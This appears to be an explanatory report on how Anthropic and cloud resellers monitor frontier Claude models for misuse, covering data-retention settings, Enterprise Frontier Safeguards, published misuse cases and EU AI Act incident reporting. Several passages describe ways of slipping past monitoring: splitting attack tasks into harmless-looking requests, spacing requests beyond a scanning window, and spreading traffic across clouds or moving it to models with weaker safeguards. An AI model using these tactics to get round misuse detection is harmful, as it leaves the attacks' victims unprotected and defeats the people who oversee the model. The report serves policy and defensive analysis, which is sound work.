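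AWS complied, but it may not have been required to. The note described a request, and the published terms do not show whether Anthropic could have enforced it. AWS also had its own reasons to cooperate, since it probably would not want to sell a model that a government directive had forced off the market.

Removing a model for everyone is also easier than removing one abusive customer. Neither company had to work out who was behind an account or what that person had done. To stop the extortionist, Anthropic would have to identify his accounts on Bedrock, or AWS would have to discover his purpose on its own.

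Accounts that had opted in to sharing did not automatically return to their old setting. InfoQ advised teams that had opted in for a whole account to deploy the blocking policy to restore zero retention. But that policy only prevents people from choosing a looser setting, so the teams would also have had to change the existing setting. Otherwise, staff could use the models as soon as the models became available again, without a new decision about sharing.

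Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable 5 would be available on Bedrock again "starting tomorrow". The republished copy of her post has no date. Access must have returned after 12 June and by 1 September, when Anthropic was again offering Fable 5 to business customers.

Herzog wrote that the model came back with stronger guardrails. AWS's AI Red Team, whose staff attack AI systems to find weaknesses, had helped Anthropic improve them before AWS sold the model again. None of the customer contracts mention AWS doing this kind of work. Anthropic had also published a severity scale for reported problems, along with commitments on how it would respond to them. Herzog did not address who would read customers' stored prompts.

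### AWS takes over the review

AWS later replaced Anthropic as the reviewer on Bedrock. On 16 June, its documentation still listed "provider_data_share" as the only permitted setting for Fable and Mythos. By 23 November, AWS instead required "aws_review" for Fable, a setting that keeps the text and the human review inside AWS.

The change probably came before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, because a version of AWS's abuse-detection page that lists Fable 5 and 5.1, but not 5.2, already assigns human review to AWS. AWS has not published a reason for the change, though the change directly addressed Farris's complaint about neutrality. It would also have helped the customer with health data, whose existing agreement with AWS might cover AWS's own reviewers.

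AWS now ranks its four settings from strictest to most permissive: "none", "default", "aws_review" and "provider_data_share". A customer can use a model if the setting that applies is at least as permissive as the model requires. Fable requires "aws_review", so the older "provider_data_share" setting also works, even though AWS no longer shares anything under it. AWS reasons that a customer who agreed to let the developer see its text has also agreed to let AWS see it.

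AWS recommends switching to "aws_review" because it describes what actually happens. A better reason may be that, if AWS ever resumed sharing text with developers, an account still on the old setting might already have given permission.

Suppose a bank sets its AWS account in Virginia to "none" but allows "aws_review" for one research project. Its payments project has no setting of its own. Some of the bank's staff use Bedrock in Stockholm, where nobody has configured anything.

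| Source of the request | Model | Setting that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research project, Virginia | Fable 5.1 | "aws_review", from the project | The request goes through. AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it. |
| Research project, Virginia | Opus 4.8 | "aws_review", from the project | The request goes through. AWS stores nothing, because this model does not require it. |
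| Payments project, Virginia | Fable 5.1 | "none", from the account | AWS refuses the request. |
| Stockholm | Fable 5.1 | The model's default, because the bank has set nothing | AWS refuses the request until the bank opts in. |

The bank can therefore try Fable in one project without exposing the rest of its traffic. But project settings work only through the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests). If the bank uses the older one, it has to permit review for its whole account in that region, though AWS still stores text only for models that require it.

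With AWS as the reviewer, no company could monitor use across clouds any more. AWS could compare Fable requests from different Bedrock customers, although it does not say whether its software does so. Anthropic could examine traffic on the services it ran. In the hospital example, the extortionist's requests would again be split between AWS and Anthropic. The switch gave many customers what they wanted, but Anthropic lost much of what it had gained in June.

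### Google and Anthropic describe sharing differently

Google Cloud instructs customers to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that retained data from Google Cloud's platform stays in Google Cloud.

Google sells two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google, which may explain part of the confusion. This does not fully explain the conflict, because Google's instruction does not distinguish between the versions and Anthropic's statement covers the platform on which Google sells the models.

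Farris's explanation of the similar conflict over Bedrock may apply here too. Google could keep the text on its own machines and let Anthropic's software examine it there. That would fit Google's statement that both Google and the developers run automated tools on logged data, and Anthropic's contract, in which customers agree that Anthropic may process their Covered Model data from cloud platforms.

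Alternatively, Google may not have updated an instruction from June. The instruction names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Google applies its strict monitoring to every version of both models. AWS's documentation contained a similar requirement before AWS switched to its own reviewers.

The first explanation seems more likely because it accounts for more of what both companies say. Neither company has confirmed it, and a customer still cannot tell whether an Anthropic employee could read a flagged prompt. If Anthropic's tools can read Google's logs, Anthropic could look for attacks that cross clouds by comparing Fable traffic there with traffic on its own services. Otherwise Google, like AWS, sees only what happens on its own cloud.

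### Customers get to keep the text

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a third approach, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. EFS would keep the text in a customer's own cloud storage. Software would scan it for misuse and alert the customer, and no Anthropic employee would need to read it. Anthropic said it had designed EFS with AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

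Anthropic also faced competition from OpenAI. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers. It looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or outputs. Anthropic had warned that its own rule would be risky if competitors did not follow it.

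Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Individual subscribers got no such concession and stayed under the June policy.

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. This seems to conflict with its argument in the same announcement that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period. It was also exempting large enterprises from the June rule, even though it had cited stolen enterprise logins as a reason for that rule. Anthropic presumably considered the added risk acceptable for a few months, or judged that eligible customers were less likely to be a source of misuse.

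Some monitoring continued under the exemption. Even under its own zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers, so it could notice an account that repeatedly triggered the classifiers, but not a series of harmless-looking requests. If a customer used Bedrock or the Google-managed version, Anthropic might not have even those results.

### How EFS works

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It is available on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Claude Platform on AWS. Foundry support is still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

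After the model answers a request, the system writes an encrypted record to the customer's cloud storage and deletes any temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the output and the model's reasoning. The customer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit logs. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic software run by the cloud service performs "occasional 15-minute scans" of these records.

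If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case lists the type of harm and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

It is less clear how the customer can read the conversations it is supposed to investigate. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) that the customer's own staff cannot directly read the encrypted records. A company that keeps separate, readable logs could look up the flagged conversations there. Anthropic may also provide some way to open the records. Without either, the security team might know that an account had triggered a hacking alert but not what anyone had asked.

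EFS should work well for stolen logins, because the customer is the victim and its staff can find out whether the login's real owner sent the requests. They can also find out whether an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions. But the customer needs people who can investigate promptly. A large bank has a security team on duty at all hours, while a smaller firm may leave an alert unread over a weekend. That delay could also matter if the law requires someone to report the incident.

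The design is much weaker against a dishonest customer, because the alert goes to the person causing the harm. Anthropic limits this risk by offering EFS only to eligible organisations. The extortionist would be unlikely to qualify with accounts opened under false names, so AWS would keep storing his Fable requests under its ordinary rule. An executive who controls a company's security team would be harder to deal with, because Anthropic could not read the conversations and would have to notice that the company's reports did not make sense.

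Turow says Anthropic also receives an alert, without access to the related data. That may not be true on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, where the cloud company operates the safeguards and the entire data flow stays in its environment. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic still receives an alert there or has to wait for the customer or the cloud company to tell it.

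EFS therefore doesn't let Anthropic look across customers and clouds the way it could in June. Anthropic could notice that several customers had received similar alerts on the same day, but it could not read the prompts to see whether one attacker had sent them. Anthropic hasn't said whether the scanning software compares different customers' records. A cloud company that operates the safeguards for many customers might be able to compare their records, but only within its own cloud.

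Anthropic also has not disclosed how far back the software looks. Its announcement describes a "rolling window" of traffic, and Help Net Security noted that an attacker might avoid detection by spacing requests further apart than the window's length. The 30-day storage rule limits the window to 30 days in most cases, but it could be much shorter.

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers ordinary requests but not uploaded files or Anthropic's managed agents, which run long tasks on a customer's behalf. Anthropic stores data from those features under its usual policies. A customer who assumes that EFS covers its whole account could leave sensitive documents with Anthropic by mistake.

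### What changes after 31 December

AWS has said that Bedrock customers eligible for EFS will have zero data retention on Fable through 31 December 2026. After that, all their Fable traffic will be stored for up to 30 days so that software can check it for abuse. Customers who have set up EFS can use their own storage. AWS does not say explicitly what happens to eligible customers who haven't, but its wording suggests that AWS will store their traffic.

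AWS also doesn't say clearly whether its staff may review traffic from customers in the EFS programme. It says that staff may read ordinary customers' flagged Fable traffic, but it mentions only automated checks for EFS customers. EFS customers can therefore probably avoid human review by AWS, as they can by Anthropic.

The deadline applies only to Bedrock. In September, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention "until EFS is ready" and gave no date. EFS does not yet work on Foundry, so customers there may keep zero data retention into 2027. If the software company whose login the extortionist stole had zero data retention on Foundry, nobody would have a stored copy of his ransom letter unless the company kept its own logs.

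## In known misuse cases, who noticed first?

Attackers have used stolen logins to run AI models, and several of these cases are public. In most published cases, the company running the model noticed first. Microsoft noticed the stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure, and Anthropic noticed most of the known misuse of Claude. There is much less public evidence of a reseller and a developer warning each other.

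### Microsoft finds stolen keys on Azure

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content through its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. An API key is a password that a program sends with each request, so anyone with a copy can use the model at the owner's expense. The thieves had collected the customers' keys from public websites.

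Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the tools and others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. End users mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the case in January 2025, according to The Record. Members of the group then began blaming each other in online channels Microsoft was monitoring. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others.

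By late February, Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two others, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

Microsoft sued about five months after discovering the misuse, and took another two months to name anyone. How quickly the stolen keys stopped working matters more to the people in the images. Microsoft revoked the group's access, according to the security news site teiss, but Microsoft's post doesn't give a date.

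Microsoft was in a good position to catch the group because it ran the models and had the accounts of the customers whose keys were stolen. It could compare what a key was producing with the customer's business. OpenAI had trained the models but had neither the traffic nor the accounts. In its post, Microsoft does not explain what first drew its attention to the keys or mention telling OpenAI.

According to teiss, there was evidence that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so those companies had reason to want a warning. Microsoft may have contacted them privately. If it didn't, they would have learned about the group when the court unsealed the case, about six months after Microsoft discovered the group.

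### AWS tells Bedrock customers what to look for

Similar thefts happen on Bedrock, and AWS lists them in its public catalogue of attack techniques. Its October 2024 entry, *Resource Hijacking*, describes an intruder who takes over a customer's AWS identity and sends prompts to models on Bedrock. The intruder can sell this access to others while the customer pays for it. The entry describes only the method and doesn't identify victims or give the number of cases.

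AWS wrote its detection advice for the customer. CloudTrail records calls to a model as read-only events, so a security team that filters its log to show only changes will miss them. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection product, can flag unusual use of a model. An intruder may ask AWS to raise the account's request limit, which leaves a separate entry in the log. A customer that checks none of these may first learn of the intrusion from its bill.

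CloudTrail can show that someone used a model and under which identity, but the customer has to turn on a separate setting, Model Invocation Logging, to keep the prompts and outputs. AWS notes that intruders do not usually turn this on in accounts that were not already using generative AI.

AWS does not store traffic for Claude Opus 4.8. If a thief used the model through a customer's account, the customer might find thousands of requests in its log, but no one could find out what the thief had asked for. The customer could change its passwords and dispute the bill. Neither AWS nor Anthropic could investigate whether the thief had used Claude to attack a hospital, for example.

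The catalogue entry does not mention telling the model's developer. Anthropic's Bedrock terms do require customers to report a compromised account, so Anthropic might hear from the victim. But a company dealing with a break-in will probably think of AWS first, and may forget that it also accepted Anthropic's terms.

### Anthropic detects an espionage campaign

The best-documented case of a developer noticing misuse is a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

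Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that December that one of the company's automated systems flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. He said staff immediately began to investigate (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

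Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical indicators, which are traces that help others recognise the same attacker. The recipients included other AI developers with which it had information-sharing agreements.

Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from and split the work into parts that each looked harmless. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This supports its later argument for storing text so that software can compare requests, although Anthropic caught this campaign nine months before it introduced the 30-day rule.

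Anthropic has not said explicitly which service the attackers used. It says they used Claude Code, its programming tool, but that alone does not show which company ran the model. The other evidence suggests that they used Anthropic's own service. Anthropic could examine the requests in detail and ban the accounts itself, and it can do neither on Bedrock. Graham also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic could detect the attackers because they "had to use our systems". He might have meant the models rather than the computers running them, but neither the report nor his account of the campaign mentions a reseller.

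If the group had used Bedrock instead, Anthropic would probably have learned of the campaign only from a victim or from AWS, whose abuse detection was still fully automated.

Working out who was responsible would also have been harder. Anthropic attributed the campaign to China partly because the operators kept Chinese working hours, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off. It could see this pattern because it could view the activity of many accounts together. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not tell whether the group also used other companies' models.

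### Stolen keys and outside tips

Anthropic has since found attackers using keys stolen from its own customers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks.

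In both cases, the attacker's requests appeared under an honest customer's name. The customer is well placed to spot such a theft, but the ShinyHunters case suggests that customers don't always notice quickly, or don't know whom to tell.

A third group broke into an AI vendor's test system and took keys for several AI providers. It then used them to continue its attack on the vendor and to attack others. Each provider might have seen only some strange requests from a respectable customer. If one had told the others about those requests, they would have had a better chance of recognising the theft.

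Anthropic can sometimes find misuse without the text of a conversation. It uncovered a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed singles and sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access from China, and Anthropic often catches such networks with general checks for account abuse. A reseller also has account data, so it could run similar checks on customers whose prompts it never stores.

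Anthropic notified the other AI companies whose models the apps used. It also gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got through app-store review. Google was therefore warned as the owner of an app store, not as a cloud company that sells Claude.

Sometimes an outsider notices first. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The operator was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The researchers were already investigating the people behind the station, so they could see that something was wrong without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic then removed the account and built software to detect similar activity.

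Security companies can also find an operation through its effects on victims. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of theft that delivered malware to guests over hotel Wi-Fi. In September, Anthropic described how a Russian espionage group behind such attacks had used Claude throughout its operations, and how it had prepared and managed its tools.

Google's security vice president, Royal Hansen, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Google had identified malware that uses language models to write scripts or disguise its own code during an attack. An investigator could find such a program on a victim's computer and only later discover which model it was using. If a reseller was running that model, the investigator would have to work out which company to call.

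### A copying campaign that crossed clouds

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides the clearest published evidence that misuse of Claude has gone through resellers. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

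The three companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which buy access and secretly resell it. These services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API "as well as third-party cloud platforms". One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic traced the campaigns mainly through network addresses and other data about the requests. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. In some cases, industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed the findings. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

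Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. This is direct evidence of a developer warning cloud providers about misuse, which none of the published contracts require. Anthropic did not name the cloud providers or say how much of the traffic went through each. It also did not say whether it or a cloud provider first noticed the accounts there, or whether the providers closed them.

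The warnings do not seem to have stopped the practice. By September, Anthropic had disrupted further campaigns from seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. An attacker with accounts on several clouds can likewise move its traffic when one cloud bans it, unless the others act too.

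Another case supports the worry that people will look for the service with the lightest checks. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They were choosing between models rather than clouds, but people could compare the safeguards of clouds in the same way.

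### Why few reports do not mean little misuse

Most of these cases come from Anthropic, and few involve a reseller. A case becomes public only if somebody can see it, recognises it and chooses to disclose it, and each of these is less likely when the developer does not run the model. The small number of reseller cases therefore does not show that misuse is rare on cloud platforms.

Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns on Anthropic's own service and another 100 on Bedrock, and each company detects half of those on its service. If Anthropic publishes ten cases and AWS publishes none, misuse will appear to happen only on Anthropic's service, even though the amount of misuse and the detection rate were the same on both.

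Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." Another Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is less selective than a handful of case studies, but it still includes only accounts that Anthropic could find and ban. A Bedrock customer would be very unlikely to appear in it.

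The companies also have different reasons to publish. Microsoft had to describe Storm-2139's conduct to a court in order to seize its website, and it wanted to deter others. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, but its reports also support policies it favours. In its February post, for instance, it argues that the copying campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. AWS has less to gain from publishing, since it sells Bedrock partly on the promise that its staff cannot see what customers do. These motives affect which cases people hear about, though they don't make the published cases untrue.

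The same caution applies to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no misuse of either model, apart from one copying case. The storage rule and stronger safeguards may have discouraged attackers. But both models were new and had been withdrawn for a time, so attackers had little opportunity to use them before the reporting period ended in August.

Published detection times probably also understate how long misuse goes unnoticed. Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice the espionage campaign, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key for about three weeks. These figures come only from attacks that somebody eventually caught, so an attack that nobody has noticed cannot raise the average, however long it lasts.

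## Who must report a serious incident under the EU AI Act?

Anthropic told the authorities about the espionage campaign it caught in 2025, although its published terms did not require it to. The EU's AI Act requires some reports of this kind. The company that developed the model must normally make them, even if a cloud reseller runs the model and holds the only copy of the prompts. The Act does not require a reseller that only hosts another company's model to report misuse to an authority or to the developer.

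The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they offer their models there, so it covers Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The models and companies that the duty covers

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as GPAI if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text.

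The duty to report incidents covers only GPAI models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the companies that build on the models.

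The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for a GPAI model. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, but the Commission does not accept the argument that the model's safeguards have already dealt with the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

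Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra almost certainly exceed the higher threshold. But Bedrock sells models from many developers, and some of the smaller models probably don't exceed it. If someone used one of those smaller models in a serious attack, no company would have to report the attack under this rule.

The Act calls a company the "provider" of a model if it develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A downstream provider builds a model into an AI system, a working product such as a chatbot. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude, the bank may be the provider of the chatbot, while Anthropic remains the provider of Claude.

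### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

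This definition was written for AI systems, but the Commission also applies it to GPAI models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or the infrastructure it runs on, such as the theft of model weights.

A developer would have trouble arguing that misuse never counts as a serious incident, although it fits this definition awkwardly. Claude has not malfunctioned if it writes an effective ransom letter for an extortionist, but the definition also covers "incidents", which is a broader word, and indirect harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help developers comply, also implies that misuse can count. It suggests that developers collect information about breaches of their usage restrictions and any incidents that follow. Their incident reports should cover any way someone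 got around the model's safeguards.

Suppose the extortionist locks the hospital's records and a patient dies because her doctors cannot see her drug allergies. If Claude's help contributed, this is very probably a serious incident. The case is less clear if the hospital restores its records from a backup the next day and nobody is hurt, because the disruption was reversible.

The break-in might still count as a cybersecurity breach. The Commission's guidelines seem to cover attacks on the model or the computers that run it, not attacks that criminals carry out with the model's help. But the Code covers any serious cybersecurity breach that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly, which would include the one at the hospital.

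The known misuse cases would divide similarly. The espionage group's campaign would probably count under the Code because the group used Claude to help break into several organisations' systems. The sexual images that Storm-2139's customers made with OpenAI's models might count if they seriously harmed someone's mental health. Alibaba's copying of Claude probably would not count, because Alibaba took the model's answers and not its weights.

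If AWS closes the extortionist's accounts before he attacks, the case is only a "near miss", the Code's term for an incident that could have happened but did not. Developers commit to reporting near misses only as background to a serious incident that did happen. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *EU AI Act* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives developers some leeway in borderline cases.

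### What the developer must report, and how fast

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. Providers send these reports through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

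The Act says only that reports must arrive "without undue delay". The actual numbers come from the Code:

| Harm that the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

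Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, without proof. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer keeps its documentation for at least five years.

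The final report should include a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Anthropic would struggle to write this for an incident on Bedrock, because AWS has the inputs and outputs. The Code allows for such gaps by asking developers to report "to the best of their knowledge" and record what information they do not yet have.

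Little information might reach the AI Office. Suppose the extortionist sends his requests to Fable on Bedrock on 20 February and attacks the hospital on 1 March. On 4 March, AWS's reviewers read some flagged requests, suspect a connection with the attack and close his accounts. Anthropic hears nothing until 29 March, when the police find Claude's answers on his laptop and call the company. If the attack irreversibly disrupted the hospital, Anthropic's initial report is due on 31 March.

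Anthropic could meet that deadline, but the AI Office would learn of the incident almost four weeks after AWS suspected it. AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days, so it would have been due to delete the February requests by 22 March. AWS might have kept a copy for its own investigation, but it does not promise to. The five-year rule would not help, because it covers only what Anthropic has gathered.

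The Code addresses part of this problem. It warns that information about an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer hears of it, and calls for developers to set up ways of tracking information in advance.

### How the developer is supposed to find out

The Code commits developers to look for incidents beyond their own logs, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and databases of past incidents. It also commits them to make it easier for downstream companies, users and other third parties to report incidents to the developer or the authorities, by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

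AWS would presumably count as a third party, so Anthropic should tell AWS where to send a report, but AWS does not have to send one. Voluntary reporting works best when the third party wants the developer to know. A software company whose login has been stolen may well report it. AWS has less to gain from reporting a customer it has already removed, particularly if the report suggests that AWS was slow to notice.

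Developers also commit to monitoring a model for as long as it is available on the market. If Anthropic stopped selling an old model itself but left it on Bedrock, it would still have to monitor that model. The Code lists possible methods, including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs or metadata. The "classifier metrics" that AWS offered to share with developers in June 2026 would have fitted this description. Developers must monitor their models inside any AI systems they offer themselves, but the Code has no equally specific requirement for models on another company's cloud.

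Other parts of the Code give a developer more reason to consider its resellers. Safeguards must be appropriate to the model's "release and distribution strategy". If Anthropic knows that one cloud stores nothing and another stores everything, its safeguards should presumably reflect the difference. The Code mentions agreements to share information with licensees and downstream companies only as something that cooperation "may involve".

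The Commission could reasonably expect more than this minimum. Article 55 requires the provider to "keep track of" incidents, which seems to call for active work. A developer that sold its model through three clouds without asking any of them to report serious misuse would struggle to show that it was keeping track. But the Act gives a developer no power to make a reseller share customers' data, and privacy law or customer contracts may limit what the reseller can pass on. Anthropic could still ask resellers for a short notice with the date, the type of harm and what the reseller did in response, without any customer prompts.

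### The developer remains the provider on a cloud

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Commission lists a first release through a cloud computing service as one way to do this. It does not specify whether the developer or the cloud company places the model on the market in that case, and none of its examples involves a company like AWS reselling another company's model.

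In the closest examples, the developer is the provider, whether it uploads a model to an online repository that another company hosts or supplies the model to another company that builds it into a product. AWS does more than a repository, since it runs Claude, bills customers and checks for misuse, but the definition of a provider depends on who developed the model and whose name is on it. Anthropic developed Claude and sells it as Claude, so it is almost certainly the provider on Bedrock too.

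The same reasoning applies whichever company runs the model. Anthropic has the same duty to report serious incidents on Bedrock as on Foundry, although it can read the prompts only on Foundry. The company with the duty to report may therefore have much less evidence than the reseller.

A developer cannot easily avoid the Act by handing over its model outside the EU. If it gives the model to a company in the United States and that company builds it into a product for sale in Europe, the Commission still treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU, the company that brings the product to Europe becomes the provider instead. The guidelines do not apply this exception to a cloud that only hosts the model, although it would be strange if nobody were responsible in that case.

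The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. A reseller could also face reporting duties under other EU laws on cybersecurity, online platforms and data protection.

### When modifying a model makes the reseller a provider

A reseller might train a model further, for example to make it better at medical notes. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects how general, capable or risky the model is. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

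Suppose a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model, and a reseller uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to make the medical version. The reseller has used about 8% of the original amount, so the developer remains the provider. To become the provider, the reseller would have to use more than a third of the original amount, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is four times what it used here. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large.

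If the reseller does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same medical version would exceed this limit, and the reseller would become its provider. The reseller therefore has a good reason to ask the developer for the figure, because not knowing it could give the reseller a duty to report incidents.

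A reseller that modifies a model enough to cross the threshold takes on the full duties for systemic risk. It must notify the Commission of the modified model, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Some of its other duties, such as documentation, cover only the modification. The original developer would still be responsible for the original model.

Customers can also modify a model through a cloud company's service. The Commission may consider who controls the model's weights when it decides whether the original provider or another company made the change. This could complicate a case involving Bedrock, where AWS keeps a copy of the weights. The question would probably matter only if the customer spent an enormous amount on training.

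The compute test works less well for safeguards. Microsoft can let a customer turn off the filters around an OpenAI model, which could make the model more dangerous in the wrong hands. Because this uses no training compute, Microsoft would not become the provider under the compute test. The broader test does not seem to apply either, because the filters are separate software and Microsoft has not modified the model itself, though someone could argue that it applies because the risk has changed significantly. If neither test applies, OpenAI would have the duty to report what happened after the filters were turned off.

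### Selling the model under another name or inside a product

The provider is easiest to identify when a reseller commissions a model. For example, if AWS paid another company to develop a model and then sold it as an Amazon model, AWS would be the provider.

If AWS renamed Claude "Amazon Writer", it probably would not become the model's provider. It would be selling the model under its own name, but it would not have developed Claude or had it developed. Anthropic would also have already placed Claude on the EU market, and only the first release counts as placing a model on the market.

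Under Article 25 of the Act, a distributor or other third party that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market normally becomes its provider. The Act has no equivalent rule for GPAI models. This suggests that lawmakers did not intend a new name alone to transfer a provider's duties, although they may not have considered the question.

The hardest case is a model that has been sold in Europe only under a reseller's name. Read literally, the definition of a provider fits neither company well, because the developer did not sell the model under its own brand and the reseller did not make or commission it. The Commission would probably treat the developer as the provider, because its guidelines give that role to a company that first supplies a model to another company in the EU, and they do not mention branding.

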